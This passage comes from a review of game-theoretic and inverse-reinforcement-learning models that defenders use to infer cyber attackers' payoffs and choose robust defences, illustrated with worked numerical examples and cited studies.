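where U(i) is the attacker's expected payoff from option i, and λ measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. If λ is 0, every option is equally likely. As λ grows, the rule approaches best response. Suppose an intruder in the manufacturer's network can go for one of three machines:

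| Target | Expected payoff | Chosen at λ = 0.5 | Chosen at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design server | 3 | 55% | 95% |
| Customer database | 2 | 33% | 5% |
| Test machine | 0 | 12% | 0.01% |

Suppose the defender adds a sensor that cuts the attacker's expected payoff from the design server to 1.9. An attacker who always best-responds will switch to the customer database. With λ at 0.5, the design server's share of attacks falls only from 55% to 41%.

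Occasional bad choices by the attacker can change what the defender should do. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which the attacker gets 0.9 from one action and 1 from another, whatever the defender does. A perfect attacker never takes the worse action, so the defender can ignore it. But at a level of rationality they cite from experiments with people (λ = 7.6), the attacker takes it 32% of the time. When that happens, the defence that works best against a perfect attacker loses the defender 99, while the alternative gains 100.

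The size of λ depends on the units of the payoffs, so estimates are comparable only when the payoffs are on the same scale. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013), online workers and Israeli intelligence experts played the attacker in the same games, and the estimates of λ were 0.77 for the workers and 0.91 for the experts. Workers were therefore about 2.2 times as likely to attack a target, and experts about 2.5 times as likely, when its expected payoff was one point higher.

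Attackers who choose consistently will still look erratic if the analyst has left out the criteria they use, so a low λ does not necessarily mean that they are careless.

### Weights on coverage, reward and penalty

Subjective utility quantal response tries to estimate those criteria. In these games, the defender guards target t with probability x<sub>t</sub>. The attacker gets a reward R<sub>t</sub> if the target is unguarded and a penalty P<sub>t</sub>, a negative number, if it is guarded. The ordinary expected payoff is x<sub>t</sub>P<sub>t</sub> + (1 − x<sub>t</sub>)R<sub>t</sub>. Nguyen and colleagues replace it with a weighted sum,

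U<sub>t</sub> = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>t</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>R<sub>t</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>P<sub>t</sub>,

and choose the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. No perfectly calculating attacker would add a probability to a reward, but people may use rules of thumb like this.

The weights, fitted to the choices of 33 people in ten games with eight targets and three guards each, were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Ten percentage points of extra coverage therefore put these players off about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. On 100 other games, the model's predictions were statistically consistent with the real choices in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's payoffs to the formula made the predictions slightly worse.

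Nguyen and colleagues got different weights when they refitted the model to the experts (−11.0, 0.54 and 0.35) and to a larger game with 24 targets (−15.29, 0.53 and 0.34). The order of importance stayed the same, and the trade-offs were roughly the same. Ten percentage points of coverage cancelled 2.0 points of reward for the experts and 2.9 in the larger game. All of these players could see every target's coverage, reward and penalty on a screen, whereas an intruder in an unfamiliar network has to guess them.

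The formula can also misrepresent how attackers respond to coverage. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes later experiments in which players chose targets with low to moderate coverage, but the fitted weight on coverage was positive, as if guards attracted attackers. A model called SHARP addressed this by replacing the coverage probability with an S-shaped function of it, because people seemed to underrate low and medium probabilities and overrate high ones. SHARP also accounts for experience, since players tended to attack targets like those they had succeeded against in the previous round and to avoid targets like those where they had failed.

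### Choices from memory

Instance-based learning makes experience the basis of the whole model. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2021), in *SpeedyIBL*, set out the current version of the theory, which psychologists developed to explain how people make repeated decisions. The simulated person stores instances, each consisting of a situation, an action and its outcome. An instance comes to mind more easily if it is recent, frequent or similar to the present situation. Its activation is

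A<sub>i</sub> = ln( Σ<sub>k</sub> (t − t<sub>k</sub>)<sup>−d</sup> ) + similarity + noise,

where t is the current time, the t<sub>k</sub> are the times when the person experienced that instance, and d is the rate of forgetting. The probability of remembering an instance has the same exponential form as quantal response, with activation in place of payoff:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(A<sub>i</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(A<sub>j</sub>/τ).

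The person then estimates each action's value as the average of its remembered outcomes x<sub>i</sub>, weighted by these probabilities: Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>. The person takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose an attacker gains 10 from breaking into a real server and loses 10 by attacking a honeypot. The attacker broke into real servers four and five rounds ago, then hit a honeypot in the last round. The plain average is 3.3, which favours attacking again. With d at 0.5, τ at 1 and no noise, the two successes have a combined weight of 0.95 and the recent failure has a weight of 1. The estimate is about −0.3, so the attacker gives up if giving up is worth 0. A quantal response model with fixed payoffs would not predict this change. This example suggests that a defender could discourage attackers by arranging what happens to them early on.

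*Assessing the Influence of Different Types of Probing on Adversarial Decision-Making* (Sayed, Khan and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model to simulate attackers choosing among four web servers, two of them honeypots. The simulated attackers could probe the servers before each attack, and the system gave false answers about which were real in half of the 30 rounds. When probing honeypots became costly, the share of rounds without an attack rose only from 20% to 26%. Sayed and colleagues conclude that the cost of probing barely affects attacks, as in an earlier experiment with people. However, the two experiments were only loosely comparable, because the simulated attackers skipped probing in 16% to 20% of cases, which the people never did, and the pattern appeared only after the researchers raised the attackers' starting expectations. An instance-based model does not need a long record of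 past attacks, but the modeller has to choose those starting expectations.

### Recognising an intruder's goal

A defender facing a single intruder may mainly want to know the intruder's goal. *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar, 2020) assumes the attacker is one of three types. The first wants to steal private data, the second wants to alter critical data, and the third wants a lasting foothold with full control. Each type has its own payoff function and its own beliefs about the machine. The defender, who runs a honeypot, assigns a probability to each type and updates it after every action. The decision model is interactive because the defender's belief covers what the attacker believes as well as the state of the machine.

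The defender can also use decoys to learn what an intruder wants. Searching for files and searching for security flaws look alike in the logs, so an adaptive defender puts out a decoy and watches whether the intruder takes it. An intruder who keeps looking for data is probably not after a foothold, and what the intruder then does with the data shows whether they are a thief or a saboteur. In 30 simulated trials, the adaptive defender kept intruders engaged for 5.9 steps on average, compared with 4.3 without decoys and 3.3 with every decoy in place from the start, when intruders often found data they did not expect and left. The adaptive defender often identified the intruder's type with near certainty within six steps. It also did better than the other two defenders on a real machine, though it was less certain of the intruder's type because the logs were harder to interpret.

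The attackers in both tests were programs that followed the best plan for one of the three types, so the defender's list always included the attacker's true type. A real intruder with some other goal would still be classified as one of the three. The method also depends on intruders not suspecting a trap. When the defender assumed that the attacker believed there was a 10% chance of decoys, the simulated attacker often left quickly.

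### From audit logs to six weights

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a payoff function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given payoff function. The inverse method needs no list of goals. Shinde and Doshi (2025) apply it to intruders in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that attackers' preferences last while their tools and techniques change constantly, so a preference profile could help investigators link an attack to a known group. A payoff function could also help predict what the same attacker would do in a different network, which a count of past actions cannot do.

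The method starts with a computer's audit logs, which record how programs, files and network connections interact. Software turns these into a provenance graph, in which each link shows information passing from one item to another. The analyst traces a known malicious file back to the connection it came through, then forward to everything that connection affected. A program that reads from a suspicious connection is treated as suspicious, and so is any file the program writes.

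Next, the software searches the graph for small patterns that match any of eight attacker actions based on ATT&CK. For instance, a suspicious program creating a new file counts as downloading a tool. In one attack, this step reduced a graph with nearly 200,000 nodes to a sequence of 17 actions.

The sequence goes into a Markov decision process whose state has four parts: whether the attacker is active on the machine, what privileges they have, whether they have left traces, and whether they have contacted a control server (an outside machine that sends instructions). Shinde and Doshi assume that the attacker's payoff for action a in state s is a weighted sum of six features:

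R(s, a) = w<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>(s, a) + … + w<sub>6</sub>φ<sub>6</sub>(s, a).

Each φ is 1 when its feature applies and 0 otherwise, mostly depending on a single action.

| Feature | Intended meaning | Action that counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverability | Leaving evidence | Downloading a tool |
| Attributability | Making the attacker easier to identify | Contacting a control server |
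| Sophistication | Using advanced methods | Breaking in with full privileges |
| Impact | Causing severe consequences | Gaining higher privileges |
| Evasion | Erasing evidence | Deleting traces |
| Duration | Staying active on the machine | Stealing data |

To estimate the weights, the algorithm assumes a version of quantal response in which the attacker looks ahead:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(λQ(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The algorithm tries some weights, solves the decision process, and calculates how probable the recorded actions would be. It then adjusts the weights to make those actions more probable, while accounting for a prior assumption about which payoffs are likely.

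Shinde and Doshi tested the method on six attacks by red teams (testers who play the attacker) in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The CADETS and THEIA systems recorded the logs. To check the weights, they also fitted them with another method and compared the two rankings of the features using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

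| Attack | Actions | Rank correlation | Inferred order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS-1 | 18 | 0.94 | Attributability, evasion, discoverability, impact, sophistication > duration |
| CADETS-2 | 7 | 0.82 | Attributability, discoverability > evasion, impact, duration, sophistication |
| CADETS-3 | 55 | 0.94 | Attributability, impact, evasion, discoverability > sophistication, duration |
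| CADETS-4 | 17 | 0.77 | Attributability, discoverability, impact > evasion, duration > sophistication |
| THEIA-1 | 12 | 0.94 | Attributability, discoverability, impact > evasion, duration, sophistication |
| THEIA-2 | 11 | 0.94 | Evasion, discoverability, attributability, impact > duration, sophistication |

Turning raw logs into a sequence of decisions without hand-labelling is an achievement, but the inferred preferences are much less convincing. Shinde and Doshi note that the lowest correlation, 0.77, may not reflect any agreement. Even the high correlations show only that two methods rank six features similarly when both use the same actions and features. Seven actions are also very little evidence for estimating six weights.

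They report that the orderings match the "ground truth", but they took this ground truth from the attack's storyline, which consists of the same actions that the method analyses. If the storyline includes contact with a control server, they list attributability as a true preference. The same contact appears in the logs, so the method gives attributability a high weight. A match therefore shows that the method correctly summarised what the attacker did, which is easier than finding out what the attacker wanted.

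The feature names make the results look more psychological than they are. All six attackers probably needed tools and instructions and accepted the risk of getting them, but the table records this as a preference for being discoverable and identifiable. Duration ranks low throughout because nobody stole data, even though one attack took 55 actions.

### Are the preferences stable?

Shinde and Doshi say that attackers' preferences tend to stay the same when their tools change. Testing this would require several attacks by the same known person or group, ideally on different networks. These data have one sequence per attack and do not identify the attackers. CADETS-2, -3 and -4 share two control addresses, so the same team may have carried out all three. Yet evasion ranks high only in CADETS-3, and impact ranks low only in CADETS-2. The two THEIA attacks also share a control address but differ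 on evasion. If the same team was behind each group of attacks, its inferred preferences were not stable; otherwise, we cannot tell from these data whether preferences are stable.

The circumstances of the exercise may explain some of the differences. The testers were there to try out recording software, so their actions may reflect the exercise plan more than their own preferences. Some target machines crashed when testers tried to inject code into running programs, which may have changed what the testers did next. An attacker who tried to gain higher privileges and failed can look like one who did not want them.

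There is better evidence that attackers have personal habits. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 security professionals who took psychological tests and then attacked a simulated company network. Differences between people accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how often they used 11 kinds of action. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of reflective thinking did 2.3 times as much lateral movement relative to reconnaissance. But each person carried out only one operation, so the results do not show that these habits would last. Attackers' surroundings also affect their behaviour. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the wider project that produced these data, found that planted files and fake accounts drew attackers away from the real route.

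### One set of actions, many explanations

More data of the same kind would not fully solve the problem, because many payoff functions lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an intruder takes over an administrator's account and then copies the manufacturer's design files. The intruder may value the files at 100 and the account at nothing, or may value each at 50 because access to the account can also be sold. If the only route to the files goes through the account, both kinds of intruder do the same thing.

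Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how wide the range of explanations is. Suppose an analyst knows exactly how often an attacker takes each action in each state, π(a | s), and how the network responds, f(s′ | s, a). The attacker follows the forward-looking version of quantal response with a known λ. The analyst can then invent any value function v and find a payoff function that fits both it and the behaviour:

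r(s, a) = (1/λ) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − δ Σ<sub>s′</sub> f(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

A model with 20 states and 8 actions has 160 unknown payoffs. Observed behaviour provides only 140 independent probabilities, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the analyst can choose 20 numbers freely, one for each state. Using six features instead of 160 separate payoffs reduces this freedom, but only because the analyst has decided in advance what attackers can care about.

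Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, only changes the units. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that real differences between payoff functions may not matter either, if the functions all lead to the same decision. As long as the administrator's account is the only route to the files, the manufacturer should protect it whichever explanation is right. The difference matters if the manufacturer moves the files off the network, because an intruder who wanted only the files will then ignore the account, while one who sells access will still take it.

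Attackers also differ in what they know and can do. An intruder who leaves a database alone may not want it, may not have found it or may be unable to break in. *SHERLOC* (2026) shows that even in a simple linear model, an observed attack generally does not reveal the attacker's exact knowledge, capability and objective, so it looks for all the explanations that fit. Standard methods also assume nearly optimal behaviour, so they may mistake exploration for a preference when an intruder is still learning the network. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can still infer preferences from some kinds of learner, but that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

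Psychological explanations can be just as hard to tell apart. In *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) applied two models to 1,583 observations of 29 people attacking a simulated network. One was used to detect loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and the other to detect ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. The loss model gave higher scores on average but none above 0.5, while the ambiguity model gave scores above 0.5 for 15% of the observations. Carney and colleagues say that a definitive test would need a defender who acts on the model's conclusions and checks whether the attacker's behaviour changes.

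### What would narrow the explanations down

The most useful extra evidence is behaviour under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same attacker in sufficiently different environments can determine the payoffs up to a constant. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who is free to redesign the environment needs only a few such observations. The analyst can also fix one part of the payoff function from outside knowledge. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the payoffs can be identified exactly if the analyst knows a way of behaving whose expected payoff is zero in every state. Doing nothing might qualify, if it brings the intruder neither loss nor gain.

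A defender can also learn about an attacker's payoffs by deliberately varying the defence. In the alarm game, the attacker gains 5 from an undetected attack and loses 1 if the defender catches it. Suppose the defender doesn't know these numbers and raises the alarm half the time. Attacking then has an expected payoff of 2, but it would have the same expected payoff for a second attacker who gained 10 and lost 6. If both attackers follow quantal response with λ at 1, each attacks 88% of the time, so the defender can't tell them apart however long it watches. If the defender raises the alarm 90% of the time instead, the first attacker attacks 40% of the time and the second only about 1%.

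The defender needs to know which attacker it faces, because a perfectly calculating attacker with the second set of payoffs stays away once the alarm rate exceeds 5/8, while one with the first set does so only above 5/6. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that in some games no amount of data from a single defence is enough to find a nearly optimal defence. Their algorithm chooses defences that will reveal the most about the attacker's payoffs. The guaranteed limit on the defender's loss from imperfect knowledge is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so halving the limit takes about four times as many observations.

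Quantal response makes this kind of learning easier because an attacker who sometimes chooses worse options reveals how much worse they are, while a perfect attacker reveals only which option is best. If attackers choose the design server 55% of the time and the customer database 33%, the difference in payoff is ln(55/33)/λ, or about 1 when λ is 0.5. Wu and colleagues prove that a defender who could see the attacker's exact probabilities would need to try only as many different defences as the defender has actions, however many options the attacker has. In practice, a defender has to estimate those probabilities from many individual attacks.

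Varying defences to see how attackers respond is feasible with poachers, or with the payment fraudsters studied in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if they strike often enough. A company facing a targeted intrusion may see only one attempt, and would have to weaken its defences at times to run the experiment. Honeypots reduce the risk of doing so. Pooling records from several companies would provide more attempts under different defences, but those attempts might come from attackers who want different things.

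## Whether a defender can know what an attacker values

Attempts to estimate an attacker's payoffs from behaviour have so far left many explanations of that behaviour open, so a defender usually has to guess the payoffs to solve a game. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2017) point out in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* that an algorithm for finding the best strategy is only as good as the game it starts from. The dispute is therefore about how accurate the payoff estimates have to be and what protection remains if they are wrong.

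### What 80 papers assume

Collins and colleagues wanted to know why so few organisations use game theory for cyber security. They searched Google Scholar for six phrases, such as "advanced persistent threats game" and "intrusion detection system game", looking once for papers from 2017 to 2022 and once for highly cited papers of any date. They kept papers from established English-language venues that modelled a security problem as a game and gave a solution with some meaning for security. The searches found 147 papers, and 80 remained after they removed duplicates and papers outside their scope. The sample covers prominent work only up to 2022.

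For each paper, Collins and colleagues recorded what each player has to know before anyone can compute the solution, including who is playing, what each player can do, what has happened so far and what each outcome is worth to both sides. No paper stated all of these assumptions. Of the 41 papers on intrusion detection and persistent attackers, 31 require the defender to know the attacker's payoffs. In nine, the defender doesn't need to know them, and eight of those use Bayesian games, in which the defender assigns a probability to each of several possible attackers. All 41 assume that the defender knows everything the attacker can do, which Collins and colleagues consider incompatible with the idea of a stealthy attack.

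The payoffs are often arbitrary. In the alarm game, a false alarm is a fifth as bad as a missed attack, and Collins and colleagues see no good reason for that ratio. A company could measure its own costs, but it has no comparable way to measure what a breach is worth to an intruder. Collins and colleagues' main criticism of the field is that its models largely leave out uncertainty about the attacker's identity, goals and capabilities. For intrusion detection, they found no model that learned the attacker's payoffs and no analysis of the effect of a bad estimate.

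Two suggested sources of better numbers are market prices for exploits, which could help estimate an attacker's costs, and CVSS scores, which some of the papers already use. Both are more informative about how hard an attack is than about why someone would attempt it. For example, a severe flaw has the same CVSS score on a server full of designs as on an empty test machine.

The review shows how much information the solutions require, but not how much protection a defender loses by guessing that information. Measuring that loss requires solving a game with the wrong payoffs and examining the result.

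### The cost of a wrong guess

In the alarm game, the defender commits to raising the alarm 5/6 of the time because it believes that an undetected attack is worth 5 to the attacker. If the true figure is 8, attacking earns the attacker 8 × 1/6 − 1 × 5/6 = 0.5 on average. The attacker therefore attacks every time, and the defender's payoff falls from −0.83 to −1.67. A defender who ignored the attacker's payoffs and always raised the alarm would get −1.

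The table gives the defender's payoff for four possible gains, assuming that an indifferent attacker waits.

| Attacker's true gain | Best alarm rate if the defender knew it | Payoff at the best rate | Payoff at 5/6 | Payoff at 0.9 | Payoff from always alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.83 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.83 | −0.83 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 8 | 0.89 | −0.89 | −1.67 | −0.90 | −1 |
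| 12 | 0.92 | −0.92 | −1.67 | −1.40 | −1 |

Underestimating the attacker's gain even slightly lets every attack go ahead, which is worse than the few unnecessary alarms that result from overestimating it. A defender who commits to 0.9 instead of 5/6 loses 0.07 more but deters any attacker whose gain is 9 or less.

That defender doesn't need to know the attacker's exact payoffs. The attacker's decision depends only on the ratio of the gain to the penalty for being caught, so the defender just needs to know that this ratio is at most 9. That is much easier to judge, but for some attackers the defender can't safely assume any upper limit. A foreign intelligence officer who expects no punishment may have a penalty close to zero, and then no alarm rate below 1 deters them.

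### Doing without the attacker's payoffs

The simplest response is to assume a zero-sum game, in which the attacker wants only to do damage. The defender's equilibrium strategy is then also a maximin strategy, so its guarantee holds even against attackers with other motives, who cannot do more damage than one who wants only damage. Zero-sum models such as Hammar's are therefore easier to justify as a precaution than as a description of real intruders.

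This precaution does the defender little harm in the alarm game, where it means always raising the alarm, but it can do a lot of harm when there are several targets. Suppose the manufacturer can closely watch either its design server or its production system, but not both at once. The company loses 10 if an unwatched system is attacked. If a watched system is attacked, the company loses nothing and the attacker gains nothing. The likely intruder is a spy who values the designs at 10 and sabotage of the production system at only 1.

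Let x be the share of time the company watches the design server. Attacking the design server earns the spy 10(1 − x) on average, and attacking the production system earns x. The spy prefers the designs as long as x is below 10/11, or about 91%. By keeping x just under that threshold, the company reduces its expected loss to about 0.9. In the zero-sum version, the company ignores what it knows about the spy, treats sabotage as equally attractive and splits its time evenly, which raises its expected loss to 5, more than five times as much.

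However, the 91% strategy can fail if the company misjudges what the intruder values. If sabotage is worth 2 to the intruder instead of 1, the intruder attacks the production system, which the company rarely watches, and the expected loss is about 9.1.

Even the zero-sum approach needs reliable numbers for the defender's own losses. *Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2020) proves that when the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum stochastic game are uncertain, the modeller can only place the game's value within an interval, which can be computed by working backwards through the game.

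### A list of attackers or a range of payoffs

A company that knows something about its attackers, but not their exact payoffs, can write down several possible types with a probability for each. It then chooses the commitment with the best average result, given that each type will respond in its own way. If the company puts the chance that sabotage is worth 2 at 5%, and otherwise thinks it is worth 1, it should still watch the design server about 91% of the time. The expected loss is then

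0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 9.1 = 1.3.

Once the chance exceeds about 9%, the defender does better by reducing the rate to 83%. Both types of attacker then prefer the designs, and the expected loss is 1.7 against either type.

The defender can also revise the probabilities as evidence comes in. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses this approach to protect groups of small energy sources that an operator runs as one plant. The operator starts with beliefs about the attacker's profile and adapts its detection strategy to what it detects.

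A Bayesian model requires the defender's list of attacker types to include the true attacker, but Collins and colleagues report that these models typically allow only two possible payoff functions. The defender also has to see some of the attacker's actions to update its beliefs, and a good intruder tries to hide them. Experts must supply probabilities that they may have no basis for, and long lists of types take a lot of computing time.

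*Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) requires less information from experts. The defender specifies only a lowest and a highest value for each attacker payoff, then looks for the commitment that gives the defender the best worst-case payoff. Under any commitment, the attacker's expected payoff from each target has a minimum and a maximum. The attacker can always get at least the largest of these minimums, so a target is at risk only if its maximum reaches that level.

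For the manufacturer, suppose sabotage is worth somewhere between 1 and 2:

- If the company watches the design server 80% of the time, attacking it earns the spy 2, while sabotage earns between 0.8 and 1.6. Only the design server is at risk, and the expected loss is 2.
- At 90%, attacking the design server earns 1 and sabotage earns between 0.9 and 1.8. Both targets are at risk, and the worst expected loss is 9.
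- The best rate is about 83%, with a guaranteed loss of no more than 1.7.

The company loses 0.8 more than if it had known that sabotage was worth 1, but it avoids the loss of 9.1. Its loss is still far smaller than the zero-sum loss of 5.

The algorithm finds the highest payoff that the available guards can guarantee by testing possible payoffs and narrowing the range. It solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact method needed for games with 300. In 200 randomly generated games, planning for intervals lowered the defender's payoff only slightly when the original payoffs were correct.

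Kiekintveld and colleagues also tested replacing each uncertain payoff with its average, which did badly in every class of game they tried. The manufacturer's case shows why. If sabotage is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2 to the attacker, a company that plans for 1.5 watches the design server 87% of the time. Half of its possible attackers then choose the production system, and its average loss is 5, the same as if it had assumed a zero-sum game. In both the tests and the example, the attacker picks one target from a list, which is much simpler than moving through a network.

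*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (September 2026) applies the same idea to attack paths. It gives each path a score for what the attacker can expect from it, and adds a margin equal to the largest credible error in that score. The defender then solves the same kind of problem as before. The margin is difficult to choose, because the guarantee fails if it is too small, and the defender's strategy is close to maximin if it is very large.

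For that reason, *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) proposed minimax regret, a less conservative rule that minimizes the defender's largest possible regret. Regret is how much more the defender could have got by knowing the attacker's payoffs. If the defender in the alarm game has no idea what an attack is worth to the attacker, maximin recommends raising the alarm every time. But if the attacker gains almost nothing, the defender will regret nearly all of that cost of 1. Minimax regret recommends a rate of 5/6 instead. At that rate, the defender wastes 0.83 on alarms if the attacker gains almost nothing, and loses 0.83 more than necessary if the gain is just above 5.

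Each of these remedies has a limited scope. *Stop the Compartmentalization* (Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe) warns that algorithms built for a single kind of uncertainty can fail when a defender also faces others, such as attackers who make mistakes or guards who don't follow the plan. Worst-case planning also becomes ambiguous when several organisations defend the same system, because the payoffs that are worst for one defender may be good for another (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022, *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*).

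### How far payoff errors can spread

Another reply is that moderate errors in the estimated payoffs may do only moderate harm. Lanier and colleagues start from a result they credit to Karl Tuyls and colleagues. If no payoff in the estimated game is wrong by more than τ, an equilibrium of that game is a 2τ-equilibrium of the true one, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2τ by changing strategy alone. This is because no change of strategy is profitable in the estimated game, and the true payoff from changing can be at most τ higher than the estimate, while the true payoff from staying can be at most τ lower.

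The bound is often very loose, because the largest error may concern an outcome that hardly ever occurs. Lanier and colleagues tighten it by weighting each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium strategy makes it matter. Write Δ(a, d) for the attacker's estimated payoff minus the true one when the attacker takes action a and the defender takes action d. Let q and x be the attacker's and defender's equilibrium strategies in the estimated game. The attacker's possible gain from changing strategy is then at most

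max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> x<sub>d</sub>(−Δ(a, d)) + Σ<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> q<sub>a</sub>x<sub>d</sub>Δ(a, d).

This total increases only from underestimating an action the attacker could switch to or overestimating what the attacker is already doing. The paper also proves two intermediate bounds that do not depend on the direction of the errors.

In the alarm game, the defender's only error is to estimate the attacker's gain at 5 when it is 8, so τ is 3. In the Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, the defender raises the alarm 5/6 of the time and the attacker attacks 1/5 of the time.

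| Bound on the attacker's gain from changing strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Twice the largest error | 6 |
| Twice the largest weighted error | 1 |
| Largest weighted error plus the average error in current play | 0.6 |
| The same, counting only harmful errors | 0.4 |
| True gain | 0.4 |

In 240 runs on three artificial games, the tightest bound averaged a quarter of the standard one. Its median overestimate of the true figure was 2.3 times, compared with 11.4 times for the standard bound. These bounds are useful for analysing a method, but calculating them requires the true payoffs. Lanier and colleagues also give a version that needs only simulated payoffs, but it covers only the error from running a simulator too few times. More runs will not correct a simulator programmed with the wrong motive for the attacker. They note that the mathematics would also cover a wrongly specified game,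 but they do not pursue this.

Like exploitability itself, these bounds also limit only what the attacker could gain by changing strategy, so the defender could lose much more. If the defender lost 500 instead of 5 from a missed attack in the example, the attacker would gain only about 0.5 by switching to attacking every time, but the defender's payoff would fall from −1 to about −84.

A Stackelberg commitment can be even more sensitive to errors in the attacker's estimated gain. If the true gain is 5.01 instead of 5, a defender who has committed to exactly 5/6 loses twice as much as planned. The loss doubles because the commitment was set to leave an attacker with a gain of 5 indifferent between attacking and waiting.

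### Ties between targets

This kind of indifference is normal in security games. Mutzari and colleagues explain that if the attacker strictly preferred one target, the defender could usually improve by moving some protection to it from the others. The defender keeps doing this until several targets are equally attractive. Then a tiny error in the attacker's payoffs can change which target the attacker chooses.

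*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, August 2026), a study of honeypots, measures how much such ties matter. It compares the usual Stackelberg commitment with a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the defender's best commitment against an attacker who follows quantal response. The main network has 16 machines with known vulnerabilities, including three servers with the Log4Shell flaw and two gateways with a flaw called Ripple20. The defender chooses the probability of placing deception on each machine, and the attacker picks one target. Both players' valuations come from CVSS scores.

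The usual commitment made the three servers and two gateways equally attractive to the attacker. The standard calculation assumes that the attacker will choose the one of these five that is best for the defender, which gives a predicted payoff of −76.92. An attacker who follows quantal response chooses each of the five equally often, however rational they are, and the defender gets between −77.41 and −77.45. Rahman and colleagues prove that, as the attacker approaches perfect rationality, the overstatement equals the defender's best payoff among the tied targets minus the average payoff across them. With an older version of CVSS, nine targets were tied and the gap was about 17 points.

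Rahman and colleagues then varied the attacker's true rationality and the defender's guess about it. With six levels of each, two networks and two versions of CVSS, this gave 144 comparisons, and the quantal commitment did better in every one. On the main network, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.49 points, or less than 1% of the defender's loss. The headline gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate test of 25 parameter settings, and they are hard to reconcile with the main result because those settings include the same rewards for capture and escape as the main test. The consistency of the advantage is more convincing than its size, as Rahman and colleagues say about the margins.

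The quantal commitment also did fairly well against attackers who follow other rules. Without retuning, it beat the usual commitment against 12 of 18 simulated attackers, including some with a different pattern of random error. The largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who always resolved near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most. It did worse than the usual commitment, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against four attackers who usually or always chose a single best target, which is the behaviour the standard model assumes.

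In all of these tests, the defender had the right payoffs. The simulated attackers made mistakes in acting on those payoffs, and in the 25 other settings the defender solved the game again with the new numbers. The results therefore support quantal response as protection against small, random departures from the model, but they don't show how well it works when the defender has misjudged the attacker's motive.

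The manufacturer's two targets illustrate how far the protection might extend. Against an attacker with λ at 2 who values sabotage at 1, the best quantal commitment is to watch the design server about 79% of the time, for an expected loss of 2.5. At the usual 91%, the same attacker would choose each target half the time and the loss would be 5. The lower rate also keeps a perfectly calculating spy away from the production system, as long as the spy values sabotage at no more than about 2.6. But if the intruder is a saboteur who values sabotage at 5, the company loses 7.9, more than it would have lost by splitting its time evenly.

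## Whether real attackers choose as the games predict

A defender who knows the attacker's payoffs can still go wrong if the attacker doesn't act on them as the game assumes. People who call attackers rational may mean only that attackers respond to incentives, that they always pick their best option, or even that they pick the option that is best according to the payoffs in the modeller's game. The alarm game shows how much these claims differ. The table gives the share of opportunities at which each of three attackers would attack.

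| Attacker | Alarm rate 50% | Alarm rate 80% | Alarm rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to incentives but makes mistakes (quantal response, λ = 1) | 88% | 55% | 40% |
| Optimises the modeller's payoffs (gains 5 or loses 1) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Optimises different payoffs (gains 10 or loses 6) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All three modeled attackers attack less as alarms become more frequent, so evidence that real attackers respond to incentives is consistent with all of them. The defender can't use that evidence to predict whether an alarm rate of 80% will stop every attack or none.

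### Why a mass attacker might wait

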